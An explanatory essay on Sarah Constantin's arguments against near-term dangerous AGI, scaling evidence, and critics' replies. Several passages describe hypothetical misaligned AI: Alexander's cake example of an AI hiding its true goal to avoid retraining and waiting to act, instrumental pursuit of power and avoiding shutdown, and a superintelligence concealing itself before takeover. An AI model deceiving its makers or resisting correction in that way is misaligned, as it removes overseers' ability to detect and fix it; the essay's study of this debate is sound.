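# Sarah Constantin's skepticism of AI risk: its influence and its critics

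## Who Sarah Constantin is and how her skepticism was received

Sarah Constantin is a mathematician and machine-learning practitioner who writes essays about science, technology and clear thinking. In several posts from 2017 and an April 2023 essay, *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, she argued that AI research was not on course to produce a dangerous general intelligence. She based her case on the capabilities and limits of machine-learning systems at the time, and people who were much more worried about AI wrote replies. She held this position for about seven years but has largely given it up, writing in May 2024 that she no longer stood by the 2023 essay.

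By Constantin's own account, she studied mathematics at Princeton and then at Yale, where she finished a PhD in 2015. Her field was applied harmonic analysis, which breaks complicated signals into simple components. She then worked in data science and machine learning at the data-analysis software company Palantir, at Recursion Pharmaceuticals, and at the self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics. She also founded LRI, which funded research on extending lifespan, and Daphnia Labs, which aimed to speed up drug discovery with automation. In a later self-description, reproduced on Newsletterly's *Rough Diamonds* page, she says that her longevity nonprofit is defunct and that she also worked on AI-controlled factories at Nanotronics.

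All of this work was applied, and none of it was at a laboratory trying to build a general intelligence, which probably shaped her view. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin recalled that people in the 2010s seemed divided between working engineers, who talked about learning rates, and "sci-fi dreamers", who talked about thinking machines. She sympathized with skeptics who said that the people building the models had no such dreams.

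AI risk has never been Sarah Constantin's main subject. She wrote two blogs, one of them called *Otium*, before starting the newsletter *Rough Diamonds*. Between April 9 and July 16, 2024, *Rough Diamonds* published twelve pieces, on topics including how neurons fire, a dubious gene therapy, and machines that detect fentanyl. Only one, *Rethinking AI*, is about where AI is heading.

### What rationalist writers feared

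The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers around the forum LessWrong and related blogs. Concern about AI was common there long before chatbots made it respectable elsewhere. Constantin has ties to this community. In 2024 she invited readers to talk with her about AI at LessOnline and Manifest, two gatherings that many of its members attend.

The concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Constantin called it "strong AI" in 2017. The Deep Dish's *AI doom*, a 2025 essay by a former believer, lists the four claims that make AGI frightening. AGI may be months or years away. Intelligence is not limited to the human level, so a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's, is possible. An AGI could quickly improve itself into one. And nobody has a guaranteed method of alignment, which means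 making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander explains why bad goals would be lethal when most software bugs are only a nuisance. Suppose a company trains an AI to make cake, but the training misses slightly and the AI ends up wanting some odd arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies that goal 94 percent, while a crystal of no interest to any human satisfies it 99.9 percent. The AI is clever enough to know that people will retrain it if it starts making crystals, so it bakes excellent cake and waits until nobody can stop it. Engineers find ordinary bugs because the effects are visible, but a sufficiently intelligent system has a reason to hide a bug in its motives.

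Constantin took the term "AI doomer" in her title from informal usage, where it means someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity.

### Three ways to doubt it

Skeptics can reject different claims in this chain. Some think AGI is far off because present methods lack something essential. Others think AGI would be safe even if it arrived tomorrow. Still others think nobody can usefully study the question before such a machine exists. Different evidence bears on each of these views, though they are easily confused. For example, an impressive new model weakens the case that AGI is far off, but not the case that it would be safe.

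The Deep Dish combines the first two doubts, arguing that current systems are not close to AGI because they lack agency and creativity, and that a real AGI would probably be decent anyway. The second claim draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a mind able to create new explanations can in principle explain anything. That would include morality, so a mind more advanced than ours should also be more moral. The essay also raises the obvious objection that humans have had the same ability for millennia and used it to build factory farms.

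A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten is an example of the view that the question cannot be studied. Alexander had put the chance of true AI by 2100 at about even. The commenter wrote, "We aren't accomplishing anything here," and asked what all the discussion had achieved, since neither of them knew any more than they had years before.

Constantin is among those who thought AGI was far off. *Link Sarah Constantin Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, a LessWrong post sharing her 2023 essay, summarizes her as expecting an AGI that pursues its own goals to be more than ten years away. That figure is the poster's interpretation and only a modest lower bound. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave an estimate in centuries.

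Constantin wrote that until shortly before May 2024, she had leaned toward thinking it futile to speculate about what a superintelligent machine would do. She repeated a commenter's comparison of such speculation to theologians counting angels on the head of a pin. She didn't object to other people doing it, but she found AGI theory of any kind hard to take seriously.

She did not believe that superintelligence would be safe. In the same post, she wrote that she used to assume almost nobody insightful enough to get AI past its limits would want to build a superintelligence, because they would see it was "a catastrophically bad idea". By 2024 she had met capable people who did want to build it, and she dropped that assumption. It is less clear whether she still thought building it was a bad idea, since she wrote that she did not know what to expect from AGI and had never given the matter much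 serious thought. She seems to have absorbed her agreement with the doomers about the danger from the people around her rather than working it out herself.

### How unusual she was

Even among people who took AI risk seriously, it was common to think that humanity would more likely than not survive, so Constantin was not a lone dissenter. In March 2023, a month before her essay, Alexander collected such people's estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. They ranged from 2 percent (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) and 3 percent (the philosopher William MacAskill) to more than 90 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong). The median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace said 5 to 10 percent, and people working on alignment averaged about 30 percent. Alexander's own estimate was around 33 percent. He warned that his list understated how common pessimists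 were.

Other well-known skeptics included the economist Robin Hanson, who has disputed AI risk with Yudkowsky since 2008. Much of his doubt is about whether a single AI could outgrow all its rivals before anyone noticed. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong reply to him, one participant answers that a hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to reveal itself by hurting its maker's revenues before its takeover had succeeded. This dispute is about what happens once very capable AI exists, whereas Constantin questioned whether anyone was on the way to building it.

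Grace, who ran the survey, is harder to compare with Constantin, because she doubts some of the doomers' arguments but shares much of their concern. She tentatively guesses that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. For example, they expect any pressure to build goal-seeking machines to produce extreme ones at once, and they dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would miss a few dangerous projects. This criticism counts against both certainty of doom and the idea that slowing AI down is hopeless. Constantin was less interested in slowing AI down, and even in 2024 she mostly sympathized with AI developers over activists calling for regulation.

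The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, called the risk from AGI important but objected to people who treated catastrophe as almost certain, partly because a long chain of reasoning with imperfect concepts adds uncertainty. He conceded that he was largely reacting to a worldview he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

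So doubt was common, and what set Constantin apart was where she put hers. A little arithmetic makes this plain. Leaving aside disasters from lesser AI, the chance of an AI catastrophe within some period is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI arrives)

Two people on a list like Alexander's can give the same estimate of AI risk while disagreeing about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. If one thinks AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving and a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster if it does, and the other swaps those two figures, both arrive at a 3 percent risk. (These numbers are invented; Constantin's argument was not numerical.) Constantin resembles the first person, and Alexander's optimism is closer to the second's. He asked readers to imagine AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s, and hoped that such systems would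 help solve alignment before anything worse came along.

Her position was fragile in a way that his was not, because all her reassurance came from the first factor. If AGI turned out to be coming after all, she had no reassuring argument about the second. One LessWrong commenter noticed this in 2023 and said that someone who thinks alignment is very hard and AGI is merely distant should still count as a doomer.

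### Traces of her influence

The documented record of who used her AI writing is thin, and much of it is not agreement with her conclusions.

In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization, ran a project to track AI's progress on published tests. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) listed eight collections that had inspired the project and whose data they merged into it. These include Constantin's post *Performance Trends in AI*, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, and a Swedish association's history of computer chess. Constantin's figures were good enough to reuse, but their reuse doesn't show whether Eckersley and Nasser agreed with what she inferred from them. They wrote that they ultimately cared about what such data implied but were starting by gathering it, and the project stopped after that year.

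A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a self-described "rank amateur", guessed that the current approach to machine learning would not scale up to an AI that transforms society, because some questions still confused researchers too much for them to make progress. The commenter's favorite argument for this was Constantin's 2017 post *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*. But the commenter also warned that people who agreed should not rest easy, because nobody could say how many breakthroughs were missing or when they would come, and if alignment proved hard, the time to prepare was beforehand.

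Alexander himself does not mention Constantin in his March 2023 post, which opens by pointing readers to related cases by Grace and Will Eden. Her 2017 posts were by then six years old.

Her essay on GPT-2 drew attention for longer than either of those posts might suggest. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes by predicting which words come next. Later that month, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) described reading the samples OpenAI had published. They all looked normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated she found that they contradicted themselves. A news story about unicorns gave the animals one horn and, a sentence later, four. A fantasy battle took place on a morning that turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when she asked them to look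 for flaws.

Her conclusion was as much about people as about machines. She wrote that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers "on autopilot". She drew on Hanson's idea that a lot of human talk is babble, which strings together words that usually go together, with no deeper structure. She also tied the essay to a hypothesis from one of her 2017 posts that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. She limited this claim to AI's capabilities at the time.

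Commenters on the post mostly disputed her claims about people. She had written that she could not tell from casual conversation how intelligent someone was, citing job applicants who all seemed bright until she gave them a simple math problem. Several commenters found this astonishing, and one said he could rank a roomful of strangers by intelligence about as easily as by height. Constantin replied that she had probably overgeneralized from her own experience. Another reader doubted her comparison of GPT-2 with the average post on the blogging site Medium, since GPT-2 seemed to him far less coherent than anything he read online. These objections weaken her claims about how other people read, but they don't change the fact that GPT-2's samples contain contradictions.

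Four years later, when ChatGPT was newly popular, the software and finance writer Patrick McKenzie (2023) called the essay excellent on why people overrate writing with little content. He thought it applied to plenty of human prose as well. He was recommending an observation about readers, which someone could fully accept while expecting AGI within five years.

Constantin also had some standing as a writer on computing. In 2023, the magazine *Asterisk* ran her article *The Transistor Cliff* in its AI issue, alongside pieces by Alexander and the journalist Kelsey Piper. The article was about the end of Moore's law, the trend of fitting ever more transistors on a chip, so its publication is better evidence of her place among these writers than of how her views on AGI were received.

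The clearest example of Constantin changing someone's thinking about AI doom comes from The Deep Dish. Its writer had been a doomer since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* around 2016, but by 2025 his estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe had "dropped off a cliff". He calls Constantin's 2023 essay very good, quotes it at length, and credits it with getting him interested in agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, which he thinks language models lack. He also draws much of his thinking from Deutsch and recent theoretical biology, so she was one influence among several. He links to what he calls her follow-up thoughts, but doesn't mention that a year earlier she had changed her mind about where AI was going.

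## The 2017 case from benchmark trends and missing concepts, and what scaling did to it

Constantin made her early case against imminent AGI in three 2017 posts. In *Performance Trends in AI*, on January 28, she looked at how fast AI had been improving on benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to compare systems over time. A short follow-up on February 20 corrected one of her claims. The next day, in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, she gave a theoretical reason to doubt that bigger versions of existing systems would become generally intelligent.

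### Trends before and after deep learning

By 2017, much of AI research used deep learning, which trains neural networks (layers of simple computing units) by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units. Constantin wanted to know whether deep learning had raised performance above earlier trends. If it hadn't, faster hardware might account for most of the progress.

She found clear jumps in image and speech recognition. On ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs, accuracy jumped in 2012 when Geoffrey Hinton's team won with a deep network. Speech recognition accuracy on ordinary conversation had been leveling off until deep networks arrived in 2011. By 2016, Microsoft's system got only 6.3 percent of words wrong on a standard set of phone calls.

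In games, by contrast, Constantin saw no clear sign that deep learning had sped up progress. The best chess programs had improved at a roughly steady rate for decades, as measured by Elo, the rating system for chess players. The one big jump, in 2008, came from better hardware and a program that didn't use deep learning. Giraffe, a deep-learning chess program from 2015, was rated 2412, about the level of chess programs from the late 1990s. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was far stronger than its predecessors, but it also used far more hardware and data, so Constantin didn't count it as clearly above trend.

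Deep learning brought no special boost on language tasks. Programs had reached the level of an average US college applicant on SAT analogy questions without it. Neural networks entered the question-answering contests in 2014 and did not do dramatically better than the best systems of 2013. The record in translation was unclear. The usual measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 1 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. The top score for Arabic to English was 0.48 in 2008 and only about 0.4 in 2012. Google's new neural system scored an unremarkable 0.404 on English to French in 2016, but human judges strongly preferred its translations, so BLEU may not have fully captured their quality.

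Constantin speculated that deep learning was best suited to sensory data and might struggle with symbols and principles. She had watched recordings of a DeepMind program playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The program found the excellent trick of tunneling through the bricks so that the ball bounced around behind them. But its paddle jerked about instead of going to where the ball would land, so she thought it obviously hadn't learned the law of reflection.

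She wrote that recent progress gave no reason to suspect that deep-learning algorithms were already general-purpose, and that she saw no evidence that they were headed for general AI in the near future. She left open whether they could be general-purpose, which she thought was perhaps a more theoretical question. She also admitted a large gap in her data, since she had found no estimates of how well systems could transfer what they learned in one domain to another. Her graphs tracked separate programs, each built for one job, so they could not have shown much about generality either way.

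### The mistake about image recognition

*Performance Trends in AI* originally included the claim that image recognition was slowing down, because accuracy was rising by fewer percentage points than before. Constantin soon added a note saying that this was wrong. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains in percentage points have to shrink as a system gets good, however fast it is improving. She switched to negative log error, a score that rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves:

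score = −log₂(error rate)

(The base of the logarithm only changes the size of the units.) Here is an invented system whose error rate halves every year:

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Negative log error | Gain in negative log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | | 2.64 | |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 8 points | 3.64 | 1 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 4 points | 4.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 2 points | 5.64 | 1 |

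The same progress seems to be slowing to a stop when plotted as accuracy but forms a straight line when plotted as negative log error.

Constantin's ImageNet data for 2010 to 2016 also looked like a straight line once she replotted them this way. In the February 20 follow-up she graphed six image-recognition benchmarks, and all were rising except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Progress on MNIST does seem to have slowed. According to the figures in her first post, the best error rate halved from about 0.8 percent to 0.4 percent in the five years after 1998, then took more than a decade to halve again.

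She concluded that where deep learning worked at all, more computing power should keep yielding steady gains in narrow AI, "at least for a while". She described the returns to extra GPUs, the chips used for training, as more or less constant, which was a little loose because computing power had been growing exponentially. If computing power doubles at regular intervals while the score rises in a straight line, each *doubling* adds the same amount to the score, so each additional chip adds less and less.

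Within a month of her first post, Constantin had conceded part of what her critics would later say about scaling, which means improving a model with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) while leaving the basic method largely unchanged. She accepted that scaling worked but doubted that it led to anything other than better narrow AI, and the next day she explained why.

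### Percepts and concepts

In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Constantin predicted that if strong AI arrived within a hundred years or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not merely from scaling up and incrementally modifying existing deep learning. Her argument has three premises.

The first is that general intelligence needs concepts. People can reason with general statements such as "all men are mortal". A program that has seen 999 mortal men can predict from the pattern that the next one will be mortal too, but to use the general statement it must also know what counts as a man. Suppose that its raw data are images of 64 by 64 pixels, and that it has found a cluster of images that look like men. If somebody then upgrades the camera to 128 by 128 pixels, every data point changes, and nothing guarantees that a cluster in the new data will match the old one. Constantin called a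 cluster of similar data points a percept. A concept, in her sense, is an idea that stays valid when the form of the data changes. (She returned to this problem in 2023.)

Her second premise was that nobody knew how to represent concepts in machine learning. She regarded neural networks as simplified versions of Bayesian networks, which handle probabilities explicitly. Researchers didn't have a coherent, general way to assign probabilities in a Bayesian network to statements containing "all" or "there exists", so she inferred that they couldn't do it in a neural network either. She allowed that the inference might fail because neural networks can be much larger and faster, or because, as a reader had suggested, their simpler structure might make the problem easier.

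The third premise is that networks are unlikely to learn concepts unaided. Image-recognition networks worked well, she argued, partly because people understood something about images. Natural images are mostly smooth, so it is efficient to break them into components at several scales, and the standard image networks do more or less that, a topic close to her PhD research. She suspected that training a network to learn concepts would likewise require people to understand concepts first. She thought getting AI "by accident" from very large networks was about as unlikely as getting a cure for cancer by accident from huge amounts of biological data.

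Most of the argument depends on this last premise. A trained network can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, so researchers' inability to write down what a concept is doesn't show that a network can't learn one. Constantin seems to have understood this, since she presented the third premise as a suspicion and did not say that the alternative was impossible. She also made an exception to the second premise for "efficiency and scale," which were exactly what the scaling optimists were counting on.

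### The April 2017 reply

That April, a writer on LessWrong objected that Constantin had offered little tangible evidence. The writer asked what would look different if networks *could* learn concepts on their own, and gave three results that ought to surprise anyone who agreed with Constantin.

Two of them involved image generators. The DCGAN paper averaged the network's internal codes for faces that shared an attribute, such as glasses, then added and subtracted these averages to put glasses on a new face without changing the rest of it. Another network, InfoGAN, learned a setting that rotated faces, although its training data contained only flat pictures and no information about three dimensions. The third result was brand new. OpenAI had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and a single unit inside it turned out to track whether the review was positive or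 negative. This "sentiment neuron" helped OpenAI beat the best previous score on a sentiment benchmark, even though no one had trained the network to recognize sentiment.

The writer also wanted skeptics to name some problems in advance, agree that any AI that solves them has learned concepts, and then stick to the list. Otherwise, each time a network solved a problem, people could decide that the problem had never required concepts. The writer felt that this had already happened to some degree.

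One unimpressed commenter pointed out that sentiment is a good predictor of what a review will say next, so it was not very surprising that the network had learned it. The commenter added that it was largely luck when something learned for one task proved useful in another.

These results count against Constantin's third premise, because the networks found meaningful structure that nobody had put there. That structure doesn't quite amount to concepts as she defined them, since the glasses code belonged to one network and one image format and would have been useless with a new kind of camera. But her definition suggests the sort of test the writer wanted, which is to present the same idea in very different raw data and see whether the network treats it as the same.

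### What scaling did to the trends

Bigger networks soon gave people more to argue about. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, depends on its size, its data and the computing power used in training. For computing power (C) they found roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

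Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, much like the one Constantin had drawn for images. Her February forecast of steady returns held up, including in language, where her first post had found no boost from deep learning.

Constantin did not foresee that steady gains at one narrow task, predicting text, would produce a system that could do many others. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a similar design to GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many parameters. It could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no separate training for each task. To project how larger models might do, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forecast based on the Kaplan team's laws, compared GPT-3's scores in 11 task categories with its loss. Constantin had looked for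 data on performance across domains in 2017 and found none, but by 2020 a forecaster could plot it for a single model.

The closest thing to such a graph today is the Capabilities Index from the research organization Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. (The scale is arbitrary. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The best scores rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their best scores have risen by about 14 points a year.

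Constantin wrote in her follow-up that the curve was "not going to bend upward". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. This does not quite refute her claim, because she was talking about the gain from each additional GPU, whereas Epoch AI tracked progress over time, during which AI companies also changed how they trained their models. The acceleration also may not be fully general. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically, and the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

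Mathematics is still a good test of her argument because it is full of statements about "all" and "there exists", which she had singled out as the hard part. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely difficult math problems. In early 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10 percent on Tier 4. Fable 5 then reached 88 percent on a revised version, and OpenAI reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra and called the test saturated.

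OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems, so a high score could reflect memorization. Epoch AI checked for this in an earlier model and reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that the model solved 55 percent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 percent of those it had. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't look like memorization. Someone could still insist that all this is elaborate pattern recognition, but then it is hard to see what test a network would fail for lack of concepts.

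High scores don't settle whether these systems are strong AI in Constantin's sense. In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Abilities also vary by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

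### Do the networks have concepts?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have run something close to the test that Constantin's definition suggests. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts share almost no raw text, but they activated many of the same features (patterns of activity that stand for something) inside the model, including features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite. Other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model produced a synonym in all three languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that scaling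 helps.

No engineer designed those features, so this is strong evidence against the third premise. It is less clear whether they are concepts in Constantin's full sense. The model was trained on huge amounts of English, French and Chinese text, including translations between them. In her camera example, the new data come in a form the system has never processed, and it is given nothing that maps the new form to the old one.

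ARC-AGI-3 tests how models handle unfamiliar material. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scores 62.7 percent when it can keep only its own written notes from one step to the next, and 99.9 percent in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Its notes described the games as compact logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played.

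This is very different from the jerky paddle in Breakout. In 2017 Constantin wondered whether programs of that kind could think outside the box but not find the box, and Astra seems to find it quickly. The evidence is only about behavior, since written notes don't reveal everything that happens inside a model. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules, which is one reason ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of AGI.

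### Was there a breakthrough?

Constantin could reply that scaling alone did not produce today's AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models, in June 2017, four months after her post. Companies later developed reasoning models by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve how a model works through problems. If these were breakthroughs, she was right that some were needed.

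Constantin's examples of major advances were neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting their connections. Her examples of minor advances were particular network designs, such as convolutional networks for images and LSTMs for sequences. The transformer is also a network design, so it belongs with the minor advances. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to place because it is a training method, not a network design, and reinforcement learning itself is decades old.

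The case for saying yes is that both changes did a lot that more hardware alone would not have done. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, transformers beat a three-year-old neural method at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware alone would take about twelve years to provide the same advantage. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. Constantin was right to disagree with the people she had met who thought AI wouldn't need even minor advances.

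The case for saying no is that today's models are still neural networks trained with backpropagation, and she had explicitly included incremental modifications in the path she thought would fail. Some of the gain from reasoning models also comes from another form of scaling, because they use more computing power to answer each question. Epoch AI could not separate this from the effect of the new training. More importantly, she thought people would have to understand how concepts work before they could train a machine to learn them, and that this understanding was missing. Neither the inventors of the transformer nor the companies that trained reasoning models supplied it.

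The second answer fits her argument better. Her prediction was about strong AI, and nobody can say for certain that the prediction failed as long as people dispute whether strong AI exists. But her reason for the prediction has held up poorly, because networks have learned much that looks like concepts even though the people who build them still can't say what a concept is.

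## The 2023 argument that AI lacks agency, and the first replies

When Constantin published *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* in April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and language models were plainly becoming more capable. Her new argument allowed for that. It turned on agency, which in her sense means pursuing goals in the world coherently and persistently by reasoning about what one's actions cause. As The Deep Dish recounts, she thought agency was what made humans so powerful and so dangerous. She withdrew much of the argument in 2024, but in 2023 it had six premises:

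1. An AI that could kill or disempower humanity would have to be an agent.
2. An agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that can predict the results of actions.
3. An agent needs causal reasoning, so that it can tell what its actions bring about from what merely happens alongside them.
4. An agent's goals must survive an ontology change, a change in the basic categories with which it describes the world.
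5. AI research was not producing these three abilities.
6. The field had little incentive to try.

If all six are true, a dangerous AGI is not close. Constantin needed only one of the three abilities to be missing, so a critic who shows that AI can learn cause and effect must still address world models and ontology change.

LessWrong readers discussed the essay under *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, a short post recommending it. One called it easily the best case against near-term AGI they had read, while others disputed nearly every premise.

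### Does a dangerous AI need goals of its own?

Many doomers agree with Constantin that the danger comes from goals. Their usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same things, such as power and not being switched off, are useful for very different goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it. Neither claim applies to a system without goals, so someone can accept both and still side with Constantin. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a follow-up to the essay that drew on hers, takes this position.

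Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that this focus on rogue AI is a mistake. He argues that the basic danger is that superintelligence will give people great power and make dangerous technologies much easier to develop. An AI could design a deadly virus for anyone who asks without having goals of its own. Constantin had partly answered this by doubting that a model trained only on digital data could invent things that work on the first try, because papers and manuals leave out too much of what experimenters learn by doing. But that limitation offers little protection if the person asking has a laboratory where they can test and correct the AI's designs.

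### Can a prompt bring out agency?

One LessWrong commenter thought AGI could begin with no goals and still become dangerous. As soon as someone gave it a prompt that called for goal-directed behavior, it would behave like an agent, and humanity would survive only if the goal happened to be safe. The commenter cited two works by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and a short story in which a model reads about Clippy, a fictional AI obsessed with paperclips, and starts to reason as if it were Clippy.

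A tool AI, in Gwern's sense, supplies information and leaves the decisions to people, like a map program that suggests a route. An agent AI makes decisions and acts on them itself. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. First, agents are worth more money, because a human who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. A trading firm that waits for a person to confirm each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Second, agents should become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on. Even a company that only wanted an excellent tool would therefore have reason to make it more like an agent.

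Another commenter objected that a prompt requiring agency to execute well doesn't show that the AI has agency. If current models lack the capacity, as Constantin believed, they would do the task badly, this commenter argued. The first commenter replied that the capacity would already be there and the right prompt would bring it out, and that ChatGPT showed early signs of it when people asked it to make plans. But they granted that current AIs were probably incapable of agency and that the worry was about future ones.

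That concession gives up most of the disagreement about 2023, and the prompt then adds little to the argument. The important question is whether developers will build systems with the capacity, and Gwern's essay is more useful here than the commenter made it. Its argument is about incentives, so it counts against Constantin's claim that the field had little reason to try. The argument isn't conclusive, because Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, which *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also discusses, offers an alternative in which people get superintelligent abilities from many separate services, each with a bounded job.

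A language model might also gain agency through imitation. The Deep Dish quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who points out that a program has to simulate the world in order to predict text, and "the world is full of goal-seeking beings." Someone could therefore ask it to imitate one. The Deep Dish replies that a language model has nothing at stake, so it can only play the part of an agent. An amoeba, by contrast, dies if it fails to keep its chemistry within certain limits.

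A reader, Ali Afroz, replied that it makes no difference whether an AI really has goals if it acts as though it does. This seems right about safety, and it also fits Constantin's definition better than The Deep Dish's answer does. She required coherent and persistent pursuit of goals, which an imitation could in principle supply. She doubted whether an imitation could keep this up when the situation changed.

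Another reply is that training would make AI persistent. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares training to natural selection. Early humans who kept working toward a sharper axe or a hot meal did better than those who lazed around, so people evolved to pursue their desires persistently. A machine could be just as persistent without feeling determined. The comparison gives a reason to expect agency from training that rewards success at long tasks. It is weaker for models trained only to predict text, and that training produced most of what language models could do in April 2023.

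### World models

Constantin illustrated the missing ability with the example of someone trying to fix a gadget. They try all the usual tricks on autopilot, and none of them work. Then they stop, look at it differently, and see that one part goes behind another, so they'll have to unscrew the front. She thought this "moment of clarity" was different in kind from trial and error. A person who has it can use their world model to work out what will happen before touching the screws.

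The commenter who cited Gwern agreed that an AGI would need a world model but doubted that anyone could tell when an AI had one. The commenter argued that nobody will be able to point to the parameters that make up a world model, just as nobody can point to the neurons where consciousness sits. So a system might acquire one without its makers noticing.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of Constantin's premise. Any agent that can handle a sufficiently general range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The better it performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate that model has to be.

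The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. Before it presses the button ten times, a researcher has it bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times. A robot that is good at achieving its goals will choose the likelier side. The researcher then raises *k* until the robot changes its bet. If it switches at around seven, it is acting on an estimate that the button works about 70 percent of the time. More presses give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for other actions produces a model of the whole environment.

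So it is possible, in principle, to find a world model without knowing where in the network it is. The result also weakens Constantin's case. She was right that a general agent needs a world model, but developers don't have to understand world models and build one in. If they manage to train a general agent by any method, it will have learned one. The theorem leaves open whether training a language model can produce such an agent.

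### Cause and effect

An agent has to think along the lines of "I need to do such-and-such, to get to my goal," as Constantin put it, and this takes causal reasoning. A barometer is a simple example. A low reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not:

P(storm | low reading) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm)

The "do" marks an action that forces the reading to be low. A program that has only watched barometers could learn the first line perfectly and still try to cause rain by pushing the needle down. Being able to push the needle and see what happens helps a great deal in learning the second line.

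One LessWrong commenter wondered whether even humans have this ability by nature, given how hard it is to explain the difference between correlation and causation to someone who doesn't know it. Another answered that people can use a skill without being able to describe it. Someone who catches a ball is in effect solving differential equations, but may be very bad at solving them on paper. A third pointed out that nobody standing in the wind thinks the swaying trees are causing it.

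The first commenter then narrowed the claim to cases where one thing regularly follows another, and mentioned a baseball player who wore two different socks because he had once played better that way. People do make this mistake and can still be dangerous, so an AI wouldn't need to be free of superstition to be dangerous either.

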